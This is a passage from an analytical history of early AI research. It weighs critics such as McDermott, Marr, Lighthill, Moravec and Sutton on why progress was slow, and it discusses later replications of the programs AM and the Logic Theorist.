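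Another fault McCarthy listed was that every so often, someone invented a general scheme that was supposed to handle any problem once a programmer had supplied the knowledge. He named GPS and PLANNER among the examples, and said that confidence in both had led to published predictions that did not come true. Each such scheme was a fresh start, although McCarthy expected that one would eventually prove adequate. He also said that mathematicians who entered the field tended to work only on theories they could already express mathematically. As a result, he thought, some of them had confused perceiving a scene, which means describing what is in it, with telling one class of signals from another. The field also lacked a comprehensive review of its approaches and results, and McCarthy suspected that this was because researchers were confused about what those were.

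The disease was not universal, since Wang and Newell had both explained in detail how their programs worked. McCarthy gave examples of the faults but did not estimate how common they were.

Two years later, McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, made fun of habits he admitted to sharing. One was the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what the programmer hopes a piece of code will do, such as "UNDERSTAND" for a program's main loop. The name has no effect on what the computer does, but McDermott warned that it could mislead a lot of people, most of all the programmer. He thought the General Problem Solver should have been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which is a fair description of means-ends analysis. He was less fair when he called GPS a particularly stupid program for solving puzzles, because Fikes and Nilsson had found its method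 worth reusing in STRIPS.

Wishful names can lead to repetition because they make an unsolved problem look solved. A later researcher who needs a program that understands stories may find that the loop called UNDERSTAND only matches words to stored patterns, and that the original problem is still unsolved.

McDermott also told the story of a researcher who writes the first version of a program, identifies its shortcomings, and then behaves as though the second version were already written. Ireson-Paine, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a later appreciation of the paper, explains that the researcher ends up inhibiting further work. Anyone who takes up the problem seems to be repeating the first researcher's work, even though there is no second program to examine or improve.

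McDermott's remedy was to publish failures. He wrote that AI was "starving for a few carefully documented failures", in a passage Dreyfus quotes. McCarthy, however, had counted rejected approaches among the field's accomplishments, which suggests that people remembered them. Both men may have been right. Researchers can know that an approach failed even if nobody wrote down where and why it failed, and the next person needs to know why.

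### Marr's standard for a lasting result

Marr, who worked on vision at the MIT laboratory, would have wanted more than full documentation. He wanted a theory of what a program computes and why, separate from the method it uses. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves of different frequencies. The mathematical theory specifies exactly what the transform is. A digital computer can calculate it step by step with the Fast Fourier Transform algorithm, and an optical device can calculate it in parallel with light. A new kind of machine may need a new algorithm, but the theory stays the same, which is what Marr meant by a result that "never has to be done again".

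On this view, a researcher produces a complete result in AI by isolating a problem, stating the theory, constructing an algorithm, and demonstrating that the algorithm works. Marr admitted that deciding whether a theory is good enough takes judgement. "Take the opponent's king", for example, is the goal of chess but gives almost no guidance on how to think about the game. Wang's theorem prover meets the standard well because it applied a theory that nobody has had to discover again.

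Marr called a solution of this kind a Type 1 theory. He also recognised that some problems might not have one. In a Type 2 theory, many processes act at once, and no description of the whole is simpler than the interaction itself. He thought a likely example was the folding of a protein, a long chain molecule that settles into a particular shape. Many forces act on the chain, but only a few are decisive at any moment. A simplified theory has to leave some forces out, and any of them may be crucial at some stage. The most promising studies of the time therefore modelled the forces in detail and ran the simulation until the shape was stable. Marr regarded the two types as ends of a spectrum.

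Researchers can't tell in advance which type of theory they need, since failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that none exists. Most AI programs were Type 2 theories. Marr feared that the important decisions in these programs, which might have pointed to a clean theory, were hard to pick out from the many small choices that any programmer has to make. A later researcher could have the complete code and still not know which parts were important.

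Marr concluded from this that a clean theory is worth having for its own sake, but a large set of processes is worth having only if it performs well. He applied this rule to six of the best-known early projects: SHRDLU, Slagle's program for integrals, Evans's analogy program, the conversation program ELIZA, a question-answering program called SIR, and Ross Quillian's semantic nets, which stored the meanings of words as a network of links. He found each either too simple to be an interesting Type 1 theory or too complex for how poorly it performed. He concluded that few of the early studies had "formulated any solvable problems".

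Marr qualified this verdict heavily. He thought that exploratory studies had been an essential phase but that the field had overestimated them, partly because outsiders were pressing for early results. Researchers had learned mostly negative lessons from them, such as that the "first 20 obvious ideas" about how intelligence might work were too simple or wrong. He also named two successes. One was David Waltz's program for interpreting drawings of blocks, perhaps the only really successful Type 2 theory of the early years. The other was MACSYMA, a system for doing algebra by computer that grew out of programs like Slagle's. He called it undeniably useful.

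The MACSYMA example fits poorly with Marr's verdict. If programs like Slagle's formulated no solvable problem and still led to a successful system, then later work can build on earlier work without a Type 1 theory. Marr's standard identifies one very durable kind of progress but is too strict as a test for progress in general. The six projects he chose also leave out Wang's provers, Samuel's checkers program and DENDRAL, all of which would have made the early record look better.

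Marr also argued that researchers had picked the wrong tasks. He criticised Newell and Simon for studying "a mechanism not a problem" in their later work on production systems, which are programs made of if-then rules. He thought chess and mental arithmetic were poor subjects because people do them slowly and badly, or with a huge store of expertise. He preferred to study what people do fluently and without thinking, such as seeing, and in a footnote he advised researchers to concentrate on problems that probably had Type 1 solutions. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks, which get their results from many numerical connections acting together and so fall near the Type 2 end of Marr's spectrum. He had allowed that Type 2 approaches could succeed, but he did not recommend pursuing them.

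### The case for small worlds

These critics accepted simplification but disagreed about which simplifications lead to further progress. Marr started with the early stages of vision because he thought they were probably easier than the rest of intelligence. McCarthy defended chess as an experimental subject and repeated a Soviet colleague's description of it as the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study heredity.

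Minsky and Papert defended the blocks world with the usual scientific argument that researchers in a new field must simplify to isolate the elementary phenomena. They also had a specific use for it. Earlier vision programs worked in fixed stages, from raw light to edges to objects, so a mistake at one stage spoiled the next. In 1970 Minsky and Papert proposed letting the stages share information. For example, if a line fades out as the program follows it, the line may be a reflection on a smooth, shiny surface, which is a clue to what the object is and may change how the robot arm should handle it. A table of blocks is a good place to test this because the experimenter knows exactly what is on the table and can see every mistake.

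They did not claim that the blocks were enough. Their vision programs worked well only on very simple objects with few shadows and reflections, and one of their goals was to handle a desk covered with books, pens and telephones. They also acknowledged that a program needs to know what flattery is to understand the fable in which a fox flatters a crow into dropping its meat, and that simplifying the story's grammar does not help. They guessed that a powerful intelligence could manage in the real world with fewer than a million statements of such knowledge. But they thought it unreasonable to start collecting them before somebody had built convincing prototypes, which the micro-worlds were meant to supply.

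Small experiments can also correct wrong expectations. In 1972 Minsky and Papert recalled that many people had expected a scheme as simple as Evans's to fall far short of human performance on analogy tests. The program's scores showed that this expectation was wrong.

### Useful and misleading simplifications

In Minsky and Papert's defence of simple models, the engineer knows that the equations omit friction and how to add it back, and so can tell where the simple model is reliable. Winograd had no comparable account of which features of ordinary conversation were missing from SHRDLU's table of blocks, so the program's success did little to show which of its methods would work elsewhere.

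Waltz's program is a better example of a useful simplification. It extended an earlier program by Adolfo Guzman, which grouped the regions of a drawing into solid objects by looking at the corners where lines meet. Guzman's program used eight shapes of corner and could not handle shadows. Waltz added three more shapes, and his program could also tell what each line was: the edge of an object, a seam, a crack or the border of a shadow. It worked by elimination:

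1. For each corner, look up the combinations of line types that are physically possible there. The complete table had a few thousand entries.
2. Compare neighbouring corners. The line that joins them must be of the same type at both ends, so discard any combination that has no match next door.
3. Repeat the comparison, since each discarded combination may rule out others, until nothing changes.

Patrick Winston wrote that researchers had expected this task to require a complicated program with a lot of explicit reasoning. Waltz's program needed only the table and a simple matching process. The table follows from geometry and optics, so it applies to new drawings of blocks. Dreyfus accepted this as real generalisation inside the micro-world, but he pointed out that the method depends on straight edges and is of no use for curved objects. Winston later conceded in a funding proposal that the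 real world needs a different set of basic elements.

A simplification can also remove the difficulty it was meant to help people study. Winston's program learned what an arch is from examples, but he had given it the relevant relations in advance, such as "left of" and "supported by". Dreyfus objected that picking out the relevant features is the first stage of learning, and that Winston had done this part himself. McCarthy expected a chess program of master strength to need to recognise patterns of play and solve abstract versions of a position. Deep Blue relied heavily on very fast search, so it could win without much of what McCarthy had hoped to learn from chess.

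Such judgements are easier to make afterwards. At the time, researchers could restore the missing features gradually and see whether the same methods still worked, as the MIT laboratory planned to do with curved electronic parts. Even then, the results can be hard to interpret. The AI researcher Philip Agre, in a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), observed that a new method can rarely be applied to a real case by itself. It needs several other methods around it, and if these are the existing ones, they may pull it back toward the old way of doing things. When the whole system then fails, it is hard to tell whether the new idea was at fault.

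### How much weight the testimony can bear

These witnesses had read the programs closely, and most had written programs themselves, so their accounts are good evidence that the faults they described existed. Their admissions about their own work are the strongest evidence. Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, had reason to defend it, yet a few years later he wrote that AI programs of its period were "brittle" and coped poorly with natural speech. He also accepted Dreyfus's comparison of AI with alchemy, but added that the alchemists had gathered the data from which chemistry developed.

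Most of the witnesses also had a research programme to promote. Several of the clean theories that Marr held up as models were his own work on vision. McCarthy wanted the field to concentrate on how to represent knowledge, and he criticised work that did not. Dreyfus described everything he had written since 1965 as a "repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition" that rule-based AI would fail, an intuition he had drawn from philosophers such as Martin Heidegger. Minsky and Papert also had an interest in defending micro-worlds, because they were asking a sponsor for money. McDermott is the main exception, because his paper was about bad habits and favoured no particular approach.

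The witnesses did not reach their views separately. Marr thanked McDermott for many conversations that had shaped his paper, and Dreyfus quoted both McDermott and Winograd as confirming what he had argued for years. Later readers also see a selected group of witnesses. The web page *Insiders' Critiques of AI Methods*, which lists McDermott's paper, consists mostly of former AI researchers explaining why they left the field. People who stayed and found earlier work useful had less reason to write about it.

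None of the witnesses counted how often researchers ignored or repeated earlier work, and none compared AI with another science. McDermott ended his paper by saying that people in other fields would, if inspected, turn out to have "equally bad faults". If he was right, wishful names and unwritten second versions cannot explain why AI progressed more slowly than physics or chemistry, because researchers in those fields had similar habits and still built on one another's results.

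## Witnesses who blamed computing power or the difficulty of the problems

If researchers in other sciences had the same bad habits, as McDermott suspected, something more specific to AI must explain its slow progress. The mathematician James Lighthill thought the problems grew too fast for any computer to keep up. Hans Moravec, one of McCarthy's students at Stanford, blamed insufficient computing power. McCarthy argued with both because he thought the field mainly lacked ideas.

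### Lighthill on why speed would not help

Lighthill was an authority on fluid flow and had never worked in AI. He spent two months reading the literature and consulting researchers, and finished his report in July 1972. He divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the nervous system, and robot building, which its supporters expected to link the other two. His "robots" included programs like SHRDLU that imitate a human ability in a small artificial world. He found respectable results in the first two areas but thought robot building had failed to link them.

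He singled out the combinatorial explosion as one general cause of the field's disappointments, thinking mainly of programs that reason from stored facts. Such a program has to find the facts that belong together, and ten times as many facts allow about a thousand times as many groups of three. He reported that the people most involved in theorem proving now said the explosion rapidly cancelled out any advantage from faster computers.

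Lighthill's argument is sound for programs that search blindly, but it does not apply to every task. A program that finds the edges in a picture does a fixed amount of work at each point. A picture with twice as many points therefore takes twice as long, and a machine twice as fast can process it in the original time. How far Lighthill's argument applies to a task depends on how much of the task is search.

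Lighthill found that the programs that did succeed contained a great deal of detailed knowledge about one subject, with DENDRAL as his best example. General problem-solving programs, he found, had always performed disappointingly on actual problems. He considered this dependence on detailed knowledge a serious setback for the more ambitious versions of AI, because the knowledge came from people. In chess, he credited the intelligence to the people who had worked out how to score a position, and credited the computer only with speed, reliability and obedience.

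SHRDLU had made some researchers more hopeful, so Lighthill added a postscript about it. He praised Winograd's thesis warmly but pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about a table of blocks. Extending the methods to a much wider subject, he wrote, "would be opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

Lighthill's view can be tested because he named tasks he thought were out of reach. He wrote that recognising handwriting "appears completely out of reach". He also thought a program could learn to recognise words from more and more speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. Both judgements were wrong as forecasts. Moravec reported in 1998 that the US Post Office was using handwriting recognisers to sort mail. He also described Sphinx II, a speech program that a group at Carnegie Mellon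 University demonstrated in 1992. It recognised several thousand words from arbitrary English speakers, and it had learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings.

The combinatorial explosion had not blocked either task. However, Sphinx II ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry. One MIPS is a million instructions per second, slightly more than a PDP-10 provided. The program also used statistical methods that Lighthill had not considered, so its success does not show whether speed or method mattered more. Lighthill's broader forecast was correct. He reported a general view that nobody in the 20th century would build a system that could learn for itself and handle a large store of knowledge on many subjects.

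### McCarthy on representation

McCarthy replied that AI researchers had long known about the combinatorial explosion, although some had briefly expected too much of general heuristics for proving theorems. He thought the central difficulty was how to represent knowledge in a program. He wrote that it is often hard to decide how to represent what is known about a limited subject, even when the programmer will accept a solution that works only for that subject.

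Lighthill and McCarthy agreed that successful programs needed a lot of knowledge. Lighthill thought this showed the limits of AI, while McCarthy thought it showed what AI researchers should study. McCarthy added that most of his colleagues expected that programs could not make substantial progress in acquiring knowledge for themselves until researchers had made more progress on representation. This claim is easier to test than a general claim that AI is hard, because it is about the order of events. It would be wrong if programs acquired broad knowledge before anyone had found a general way to write it down.

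They also disagreed about aircraft. Lighthill cited an automatic landing system as proof of what conventional engineering could do. It performed better than human pilots, and its makers had to show a failure rate below one in ten million to get it certified. McCarthy answered that radio signals gave the system the aircraft's exact position relative to a straight runway that was guaranteed to be clear. An aircraft without those aids might have to find a dirt strip by sight, tell it apart from the roads, and avoid any cows, potholes or mud. He thought only AI methods could do that. The engineers had solved a full-sized practical problem by controlling the surroundings, much as the builders of micro-worlds did. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to act in surroundings that nobody has prepared.

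McCarthy thought the problems themselves were difficult. He argued that how to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver, so chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. But he saw no way to set a date by which programs should have mastered the patterns of chess. That was reasonable for a research problem nobody understood, though it also meant that slow progress could never have counted against him.

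### Moravec's estimate of the gap

Moravec, who worked on computer vision, recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) that the PDP-10 was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. His adviser, McCarthy, thought AI needed theoretical breakthroughs rather than more computing power, and jokingly said it would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

In his 1976 essay, Moravec tried to measure how far short the machines fell. He compared the PDP-10 with human vision as follows:

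1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sees as a picture of a million points.
2. The eye can process about ten such pictures a second.
3. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges. He therefore assumed that each picture goes through a thousand operations.
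4. Multiplying these figures gives 10 billion operations on single points every second.
5. A PDP-10 running carefully hand-written code needed at least 10 seconds to perform one simple operation on a picture of 256 by 256 points. That is about a sixteenth of a million points, so a full picture would take 160 seconds. The machine's rate was therefore about 6,250 points a second.
6. Dividing 10 billion by 6,250 gives a gap of 1.6 million.

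Moravec then reduced the gap to about 100,000 because a computer does not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

The third step is the least certain. Anatomists can measure the thickness of brain tissue, but Moravec had to assume that the deeper layers do as much computing for their size as the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. If they did only a tenth as much, the gap would be a tenth as large.

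He made a second estimate that did not depend on vision. He assumed that the nervous system has 40 billion neurons and that each can switch between firing and not firing about a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion changes, or bits, per second. The PDP-10 carried out about a million instructions a second. Each was one of 2²⁷ possible combinations of instruction, register and memory location, or 27 bits, so the machine's upper limit was 27 million bits per second. The nervous system's figure was again roughly a million times higher.

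The agreement between the two estimates is weaker than it looks, since the first covers vision and the second the whole nervous system. Both assume that neurons do useful work efficiently. But for most researchers, the practical gap was larger than either figure. Moravec calculated that sharing the machine with other users, writing in a convenient language and running the program through an interpreter each cut the available power about tenfold, leaving a researcher with about a thousandth of the computer's power.

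Moravec also argued against blaming the difficulty of the problems. He wrote that intelligence had evolved separately in octopuses, birds and mammals, so it might be easier to build than people assumed. McCarthy answered this kind of argument by saying that evolution cannot reach every possible design, so what animals have is a poor guide to what engineers need.

### McCarthy's answer to the calculation

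In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the day would be enough even with a thousand times more power than Moravec was asking for, though he allowed that Moravec's increase might be part of the shortest path. He also objected to Moravec's numbers. Moravec had reduced the gap by a factor of 16 because a computer can skip unnecessary operations, but McCarthy thought this could save more. McCarthy's challenge to run a brute-force vision program slowly rested on the same calculation, since a thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds. He noted that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

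Moravec could not meet the challenge because nobody knew which thousand operations to run. He estimated how much computing power it would take to run the visual system's operations, but not how much work it would take to discover them.

Moravec's later paper in effect contains a result of McCarthy's test. By 1998, researchers had programs that could find three-dimensional objects in clutter. According to Moravec, doing this at a useful speed would take about 10,000 MIPS, but existing programs could do it in about an hour at 10 MIPS. At 1 MIPS, the same work would take about ten hours, so a laboratory could have run it overnight in 1976 if the program and its data had fitted into memory. For this task, McCarthy was right that a slow machine was enough for a demonstration, and what researchers lacked in 1976 was the program.

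But slow machines can also delay the discovery of a program. A researcher who waits ten hours for each result can try two versions a day, while one who waits ten seconds can try hundreds. Moravec made this argument in 1976. He wrote that more computing power would let researchers compare impractical schemes by experiment, and that the results would often suggest improvements. He complained that influential people in AI wanted to find the laws of intelligence first, as physicists look for the laws of the universe, and asked where space travel would be if rocket builders had worked that way.

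The essay also included a forecast that failed. Moravec expected the cost of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that by about 1986 a million dollars would buy enough power to match a human. By his later figures, a typical research workstation of the mid-1980s cost about $10,000 and provided about 1 MIPS, so a million of them would have cost $10 billion.

### Thirty years at the same speed

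In the 1976 essay, Moravec also wrote that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of AI, but that the results had been "embarrassingly sparse". This was awkward for the computing-power account, because the improvement should have helped more if power was what the field lacked. In his 1998 paper he answered that AI programs had received hardly any of this improvement, because the machines they ran on had become cheaper but stayed about the same speed.

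| Period | Typical AI machine | Approximate cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | As much as a 1998 supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About a million dollars | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
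| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1994 | Not specified | Not specified | 30 MIPS |
| 1998 | Not specified | Not specified | 500 MIPS |

Moravec gave several reasons why most AI researchers did not have larger computers. The first programs had disappointed their sponsors, who then paid for medium-sized machines. Funds shrank again around 1970. When they recovered in the 1980s, more research groups shared them, and computers were cheap enough for each researcher to have one. He also blamed habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough. The caption to a chart in his book, *The big freeze* (Moravec, 1998), lists chess, oil exploration and intelligence gathering as exceptions, because prestige or profit gave them access to the largest computers.

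If computing speed was the obstacle, researchers should have started making progress on long-stalled problems after 1990, even without major new ideas. Moravec thought they had. Machines were reading text and recognising speech, and robots that could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s were driving across country. In 1996, a program called EQP at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

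EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS, the same run would have taken nearly five years, and few researchers would have risked that on a search that might fail. The faster machine clearly mattered, but EQP was also a new program, and methods of proving theorems had changed since the 1960s. In Moravec's other examples, too, the methods changed along with the machines. By his own account, programs on faster machines relied more on learning, because they had too many settings for programmers to adjust by hand.

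Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain is also hard to test, because it kept rising. In 1998, he started from the retina, which detects edges and movement at a million points about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS. He later listed his successive estimates for the whole brain as a trillion operations a second in the 1970s, 10 trillion in the mid-1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. The last increase came from scaling up by volume instead of by number of neurons. If computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold increase adds only about seven years' delay. But because the estimate can rise, a machine could reach one of his thresholds without matching a human, and he could say that the threshold had been too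 low.

### Hanson's objections and Moravec's reply

In March 1998, the economist Robin Hanson raised two objections, which appear with Moravec's answers in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI progressed. If it was the typical researcher's, the field could progress faster by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it was the fastest computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec's list of typical machines was the wrong evidence.

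Hanson also questioned Moravec's choice of examples. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, but many AI researchers had long avoided these subjects because they thought speed was the obstacle. They had chosen subjects where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew, and they attributed slow progress to the enormous amount of knowledge that someone had to enter. Moravec's pattern might therefore hold only for the subjects he had listed.

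Moravec answered the first objection by saying that AI had never had enough money for a serious supercomputer, and that attempts to build cheap special-purpose ones had mostly wasted effort. In 1992 he tried his own robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, because the processors spent too long passing data to one another. The ordinary workstation on his desk provided 20. This is good evidence that a machine's advertised speed can mislead, though it comes mainly from one program.

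Moravec answered the second objection less directly. He said that Newell, Simon, McCarthy and their followers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to reach full intelligence through copying only conscious thought. He argued that most human intelligence was unconscious and would need enormous amounts of computing power and accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether acquiring all that knowledge would also keep pace with faster hardware. Moravec replied that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, such as if a few researchers were suddenly given vast computing power, but he thought that under current conditions computing power determined the pace of progress.

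He then offered a simple model in which human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, researchers start with 100 MIPS each, and the computing power a given sum buys doubles every year. With 1,000 researchers on ordinary machines, AI arrives in year 20. If the field fires half of them and spends the savings on computers, AI could arrive in year 19. With only ten researchers, each using a supercomputer that costs $10 million a year, the machines are ready in year 14.

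But Moravec did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then. Progress took a great deal of trial and error, he wrote, and some of it depended on luck, which in turn depended on "having enough lottery tickets". This was a substantial concession, because it means that a field with ample computing power can still be short of people or ideas.

Hanson answered that a complete model would have to include how many trials the job needs, what each trial costs, and how the rate of successful trials depends on the number of researchers and the speed of their computers. Such a model would make the dispute measurable, although neither man had the necessary figures. If laboratories with similar staff but very different computers progressed equally fast, computing power would not be what limited progress.

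Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, gave a counterexample in the same exchange. Japan's Fifth Generation project had emphasised how many logical inferences its machines would perform each second, and "not much came out of it". He thought intelligent machines needed speed but also the right structure. Moravec replied that most people in AI still underestimated scale. He said a human brain is only about a thousand times larger than a mouse's, while by his estimate computers had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million. If the Fifth Generation's machines were still far below the power he thought necessary, the project does not refute him, though it does count against any claim that a large increase in speed is enough by itself.

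### Sutton's lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton is best known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had been the most effective by a large margin. He attributed this to the steadily falling cost of computation. Researchers had usually worked as if their computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But he wrote that far more power inevitably becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

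Moravec's figures offer a different explanation for what Lighthill saw. If they are right, the power available to an AI program was almost fixed when Lighthill wrote his report, so programs full of expert knowledge would have been the most successful even if general methods had a better future. But the same figures are a problem for Sutton's word "inevitably", because for thirty years computers became much cheaper while most AI programs still ran at about the same speed.

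Sutton's view also differs from Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions were already known. Sutton held that researchers needed methods that could use more computing power, chiefly search and learning. He argued that they should stop building in their own ideas about space, objects or symmetry, because the world is endlessly complicated. According to a passage reproduced in *The bitter lesson of AI research*, they should build in only methods that let a program discover such things for itself.

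McCarthy had expected the opposite order, with people making progress on representation before machines could learn much on their own. The large language models of the 2020s support Sutton on this point. These neural networks acquired broad knowledge from huge collections of text before anyone had worked out a general way to write that knowledge down. They also weaken Hanson's objection to Moravec, because they use fast computers to handle the kind of knowledge-heavy subject that Hanson had set apart. But people wrote the text, so a language model still uses a great deal of human knowledge, even though no programmer has to enter it fact by fact.

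The notes *Rich Sutton* list Sutton's own examples as chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. These are weaker evidence because three of the four are on the list that Hanson had criticised as a biased sample.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He summarised Sutton's claim as saying that more computation and less built-in knowledge had always won, and objected that people had put a lot of their own ingenuity into the winning programs. One reader's response, *Rodney Brooks* (2019), quotes his point that most machine-learning problems still needed a person to design a specific network for learning to go well. *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a commentary on the debate, took Brooks to mean that none of the successes Sutton cited came purely from search and learning.

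Many successful image-recognition networks apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. Their designers chose this structure because they knew that an object stays the same object when it moves to another part of the picture. Brooks was right that this is human knowledge, but it is far less than a programmer would need to describe every object by hand, so its use does not refute a claim about which approach works better. Researchers could measure how much the design contributes by removing it and seeing how much more data and computation the network needs to reach the same score.

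The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* describes two studies that tried to test the lesson. One examined twenty years of papers from CVPR, a major computer-vision conference, and found that the field had strongly followed Sutton's principles. That shows what researchers chose to do, which may reflect fashion as well as results. The other found that general techniques for keeping learning stable improved reinforcement learning significantly more, across a variety of tasks, than techniques designed specifically for it. This is a more direct test because it compared the methods on the same tasks, though it covers only one branch of AI.

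### Sutton on language models

Sutton does not think large language models lead to superintelligence, meaning intelligence well beyond the human level. Many people would still consider them the best example of his lesson, since they combine a general learning method with enormous amounts of computation. In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with Sutton under a title stating that he considers the models a dead end. In the strongest version Patel could give of Sutton's argument, language models cannot learn on the job, so researchers will need a new architecture however large the models become. On this argument, a program with the new architecture will learn as it goes, as people and animals do, and will not need a separate training phase.

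Sutton took the same position in a lecture at MIT on 13 May 2026. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that he called large-scale pretraining, the initial training on huge collections of data, a "dead end" for superintelligence, though he said it had made breakthroughs such as ChatGPT possible.

This is consistent with his essay, which argued for methods that keep improving as computation grows. He doubts that more computation will enable language models to keep learning from experience. The models' success so far doesn't refute him, because his claim is about the approach's eventual limits. Patel raised with him the possibility that language models might serve as the foundation for systems that do learn from experience.

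Researchers could test this disagreement by giving a system an unfamiliar job for several months and measuring whether it improves from its own experience, without engineers retraining it. If a larger language model of the present kind did this as well as a person, the result would seriously weaken Sutton's argument. If only systems with a different architecture could do it, that would be good evidence for his position. A failure by today's models would be weaker evidence, because it might be temporary, like the stall in computer chess that Dreyfus saw in 1965.

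## Studies of publications, replications and funding

Most of the evidence so far is what researchers remembered, argued or predicted. Other people have tried to understand or run an old program, counted what published papers contained, or traced why a line of research lost support. Their findings are more direct evidence of whether later researchers could build on earlier work, and whether they did.

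### The dispute over AM

Lenat's doctoral thesis at Stanford, *AM* (1976), described a program of the same name that explored elementary mathematics without a set problem to solve. The program began with simple concepts about sets and arrived at others, including prime numbers. It kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and gave each a priority. It took the task with the highest priority and ran the rules that applied to it. Some rules filled in missing information about a concept, some created new concepts, and others rated how interesting a concept was. When the top task's priority fell too low, AM ran a separate set of rules to generate new tasks.

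Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, closely examined Lenat's account of his program AM and found the techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". They used the program to illustrate a wider complaint, that large programs with an unclear theory give later researchers no stable base. They distinguished this fault from the one McCarthy had called "look ma, no hands". They wrote that researchers now usually stated the principles behind a program, but the program might not follow them in detail. Its success then made the stated theory look credible, so nobody tested the theory in any other way.

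The thesis listed about 240 rules, for example, but Lenat had often written several of them as one large piece of code, so the program had only about 150. Lenat replied that AM's overall control worked as he had reported and that he had left out only details of some complicated rules. He added that Ritchie and Hanna had correctly guessed many of the missing details, which suggested to him that the thesis was not too sloppy. But he acknowledged that some of the passages they found obscure were central to AM, because they concerned how it wrote and tested tiny programs. Anyone who wanted to rebuild AM would have needed those details. Lenat said he strongly agreed with the article's moral and only wished Ritchie and Hanna had chosen someone else's program.

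Lenat and Brown replied in the same volume of the journal with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which is mostly about why AM had succeeded and then stopped making discoveries. Lenat had first thought AM stopped because it could not find new heuristics for the new subjects it reached, so he built a successor, EURISKO, to discover heuristics as well. This proved much harder than he had expected, which led him and Brown to think that AM's success had depended on its representation.

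AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. Elementary mathematics fits Lisp so well that a small change to one concept often produces another meaningful one. For example, a Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then applying the same test to the rest. Deleting the comparison of first items leaves a program that tests whether the lists have the same length, a step from sets toward numbers. In most other subjects, a random deletion would produce nonsense.

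In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an online mailing list, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich (1987) was not convinced that anyone had found the reason. He counted three successive explanations from Lenat and his co-authors, none of which had been rigorously tested. The first was heuristics, the second was representation, and the third, published that year, was that a program needs a huge store of common knowledge to keep going.

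Dietterich suspected that AM had succeeded because its operations for creating concepts produced so many interesting ones that almost any search would find some. If he was right, trying every combination would take only polynomially more computation than AM's guided search, so the heuristics had not been preventing a combinatorial explosion. He had some evidence from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, who had written a set of operations that rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and other concepts by brute force. But Shen wrote his operations after Lenat had published the concepts AM reached, so knowing those concepts may have helped him choose the operations.

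Shen's work, EURISKO and a later discovery program at MIT called Cyrano show that a few people took up AM's ideas. The program itself was harder to reuse. The hobbyist White_Flame writes on the web page *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the thesis gave the files' location on a Stanford computer and invited readers to copy them. In later decades Lenat said he had not kept a copy. The files were found in a public archive in late 2023, after his death, and another enthusiast soon ran EURISKO "with almost no changes".

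AM is a good example of what the repetition account describes, since researchers were still arguing more than ten years later about why it worked. But Ritchie and Hanna chose it because it illustrated a fault, so it isn't evidence of how common the fault was.

### Old programs on new machines

The Logic Theorist is a useful comparison because its developers described it thoroughly. In *Executable Archaeology*, Shrager (2026) reran it from a listing the RAND Corporation published in 1963. The listing was a teaching version written in a later form of the programming language, not the code that had proved 38 theorems in 1957. It proved 16 of the 23 theorems Shrager gave it from *Principia Mathematica*. The run took a few seconds on a laptop, and he estimated it would have taken hours on JOHNNIAC.

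Shrager had to write his own interpreter for the language, a program that carries out the listing's instructions. He worked from the 1964 manual, which he found exceptionally well written on the whole. After many months the Logic Theorist ran without crashing, but it missed easy proofs and sometimes did not detect that it had found one. A heuristic program tries steps that fail even when it is working correctly, so he could not easily tell a bug from a normal dead end. Cliff Shaw had described the same problem with the original program.

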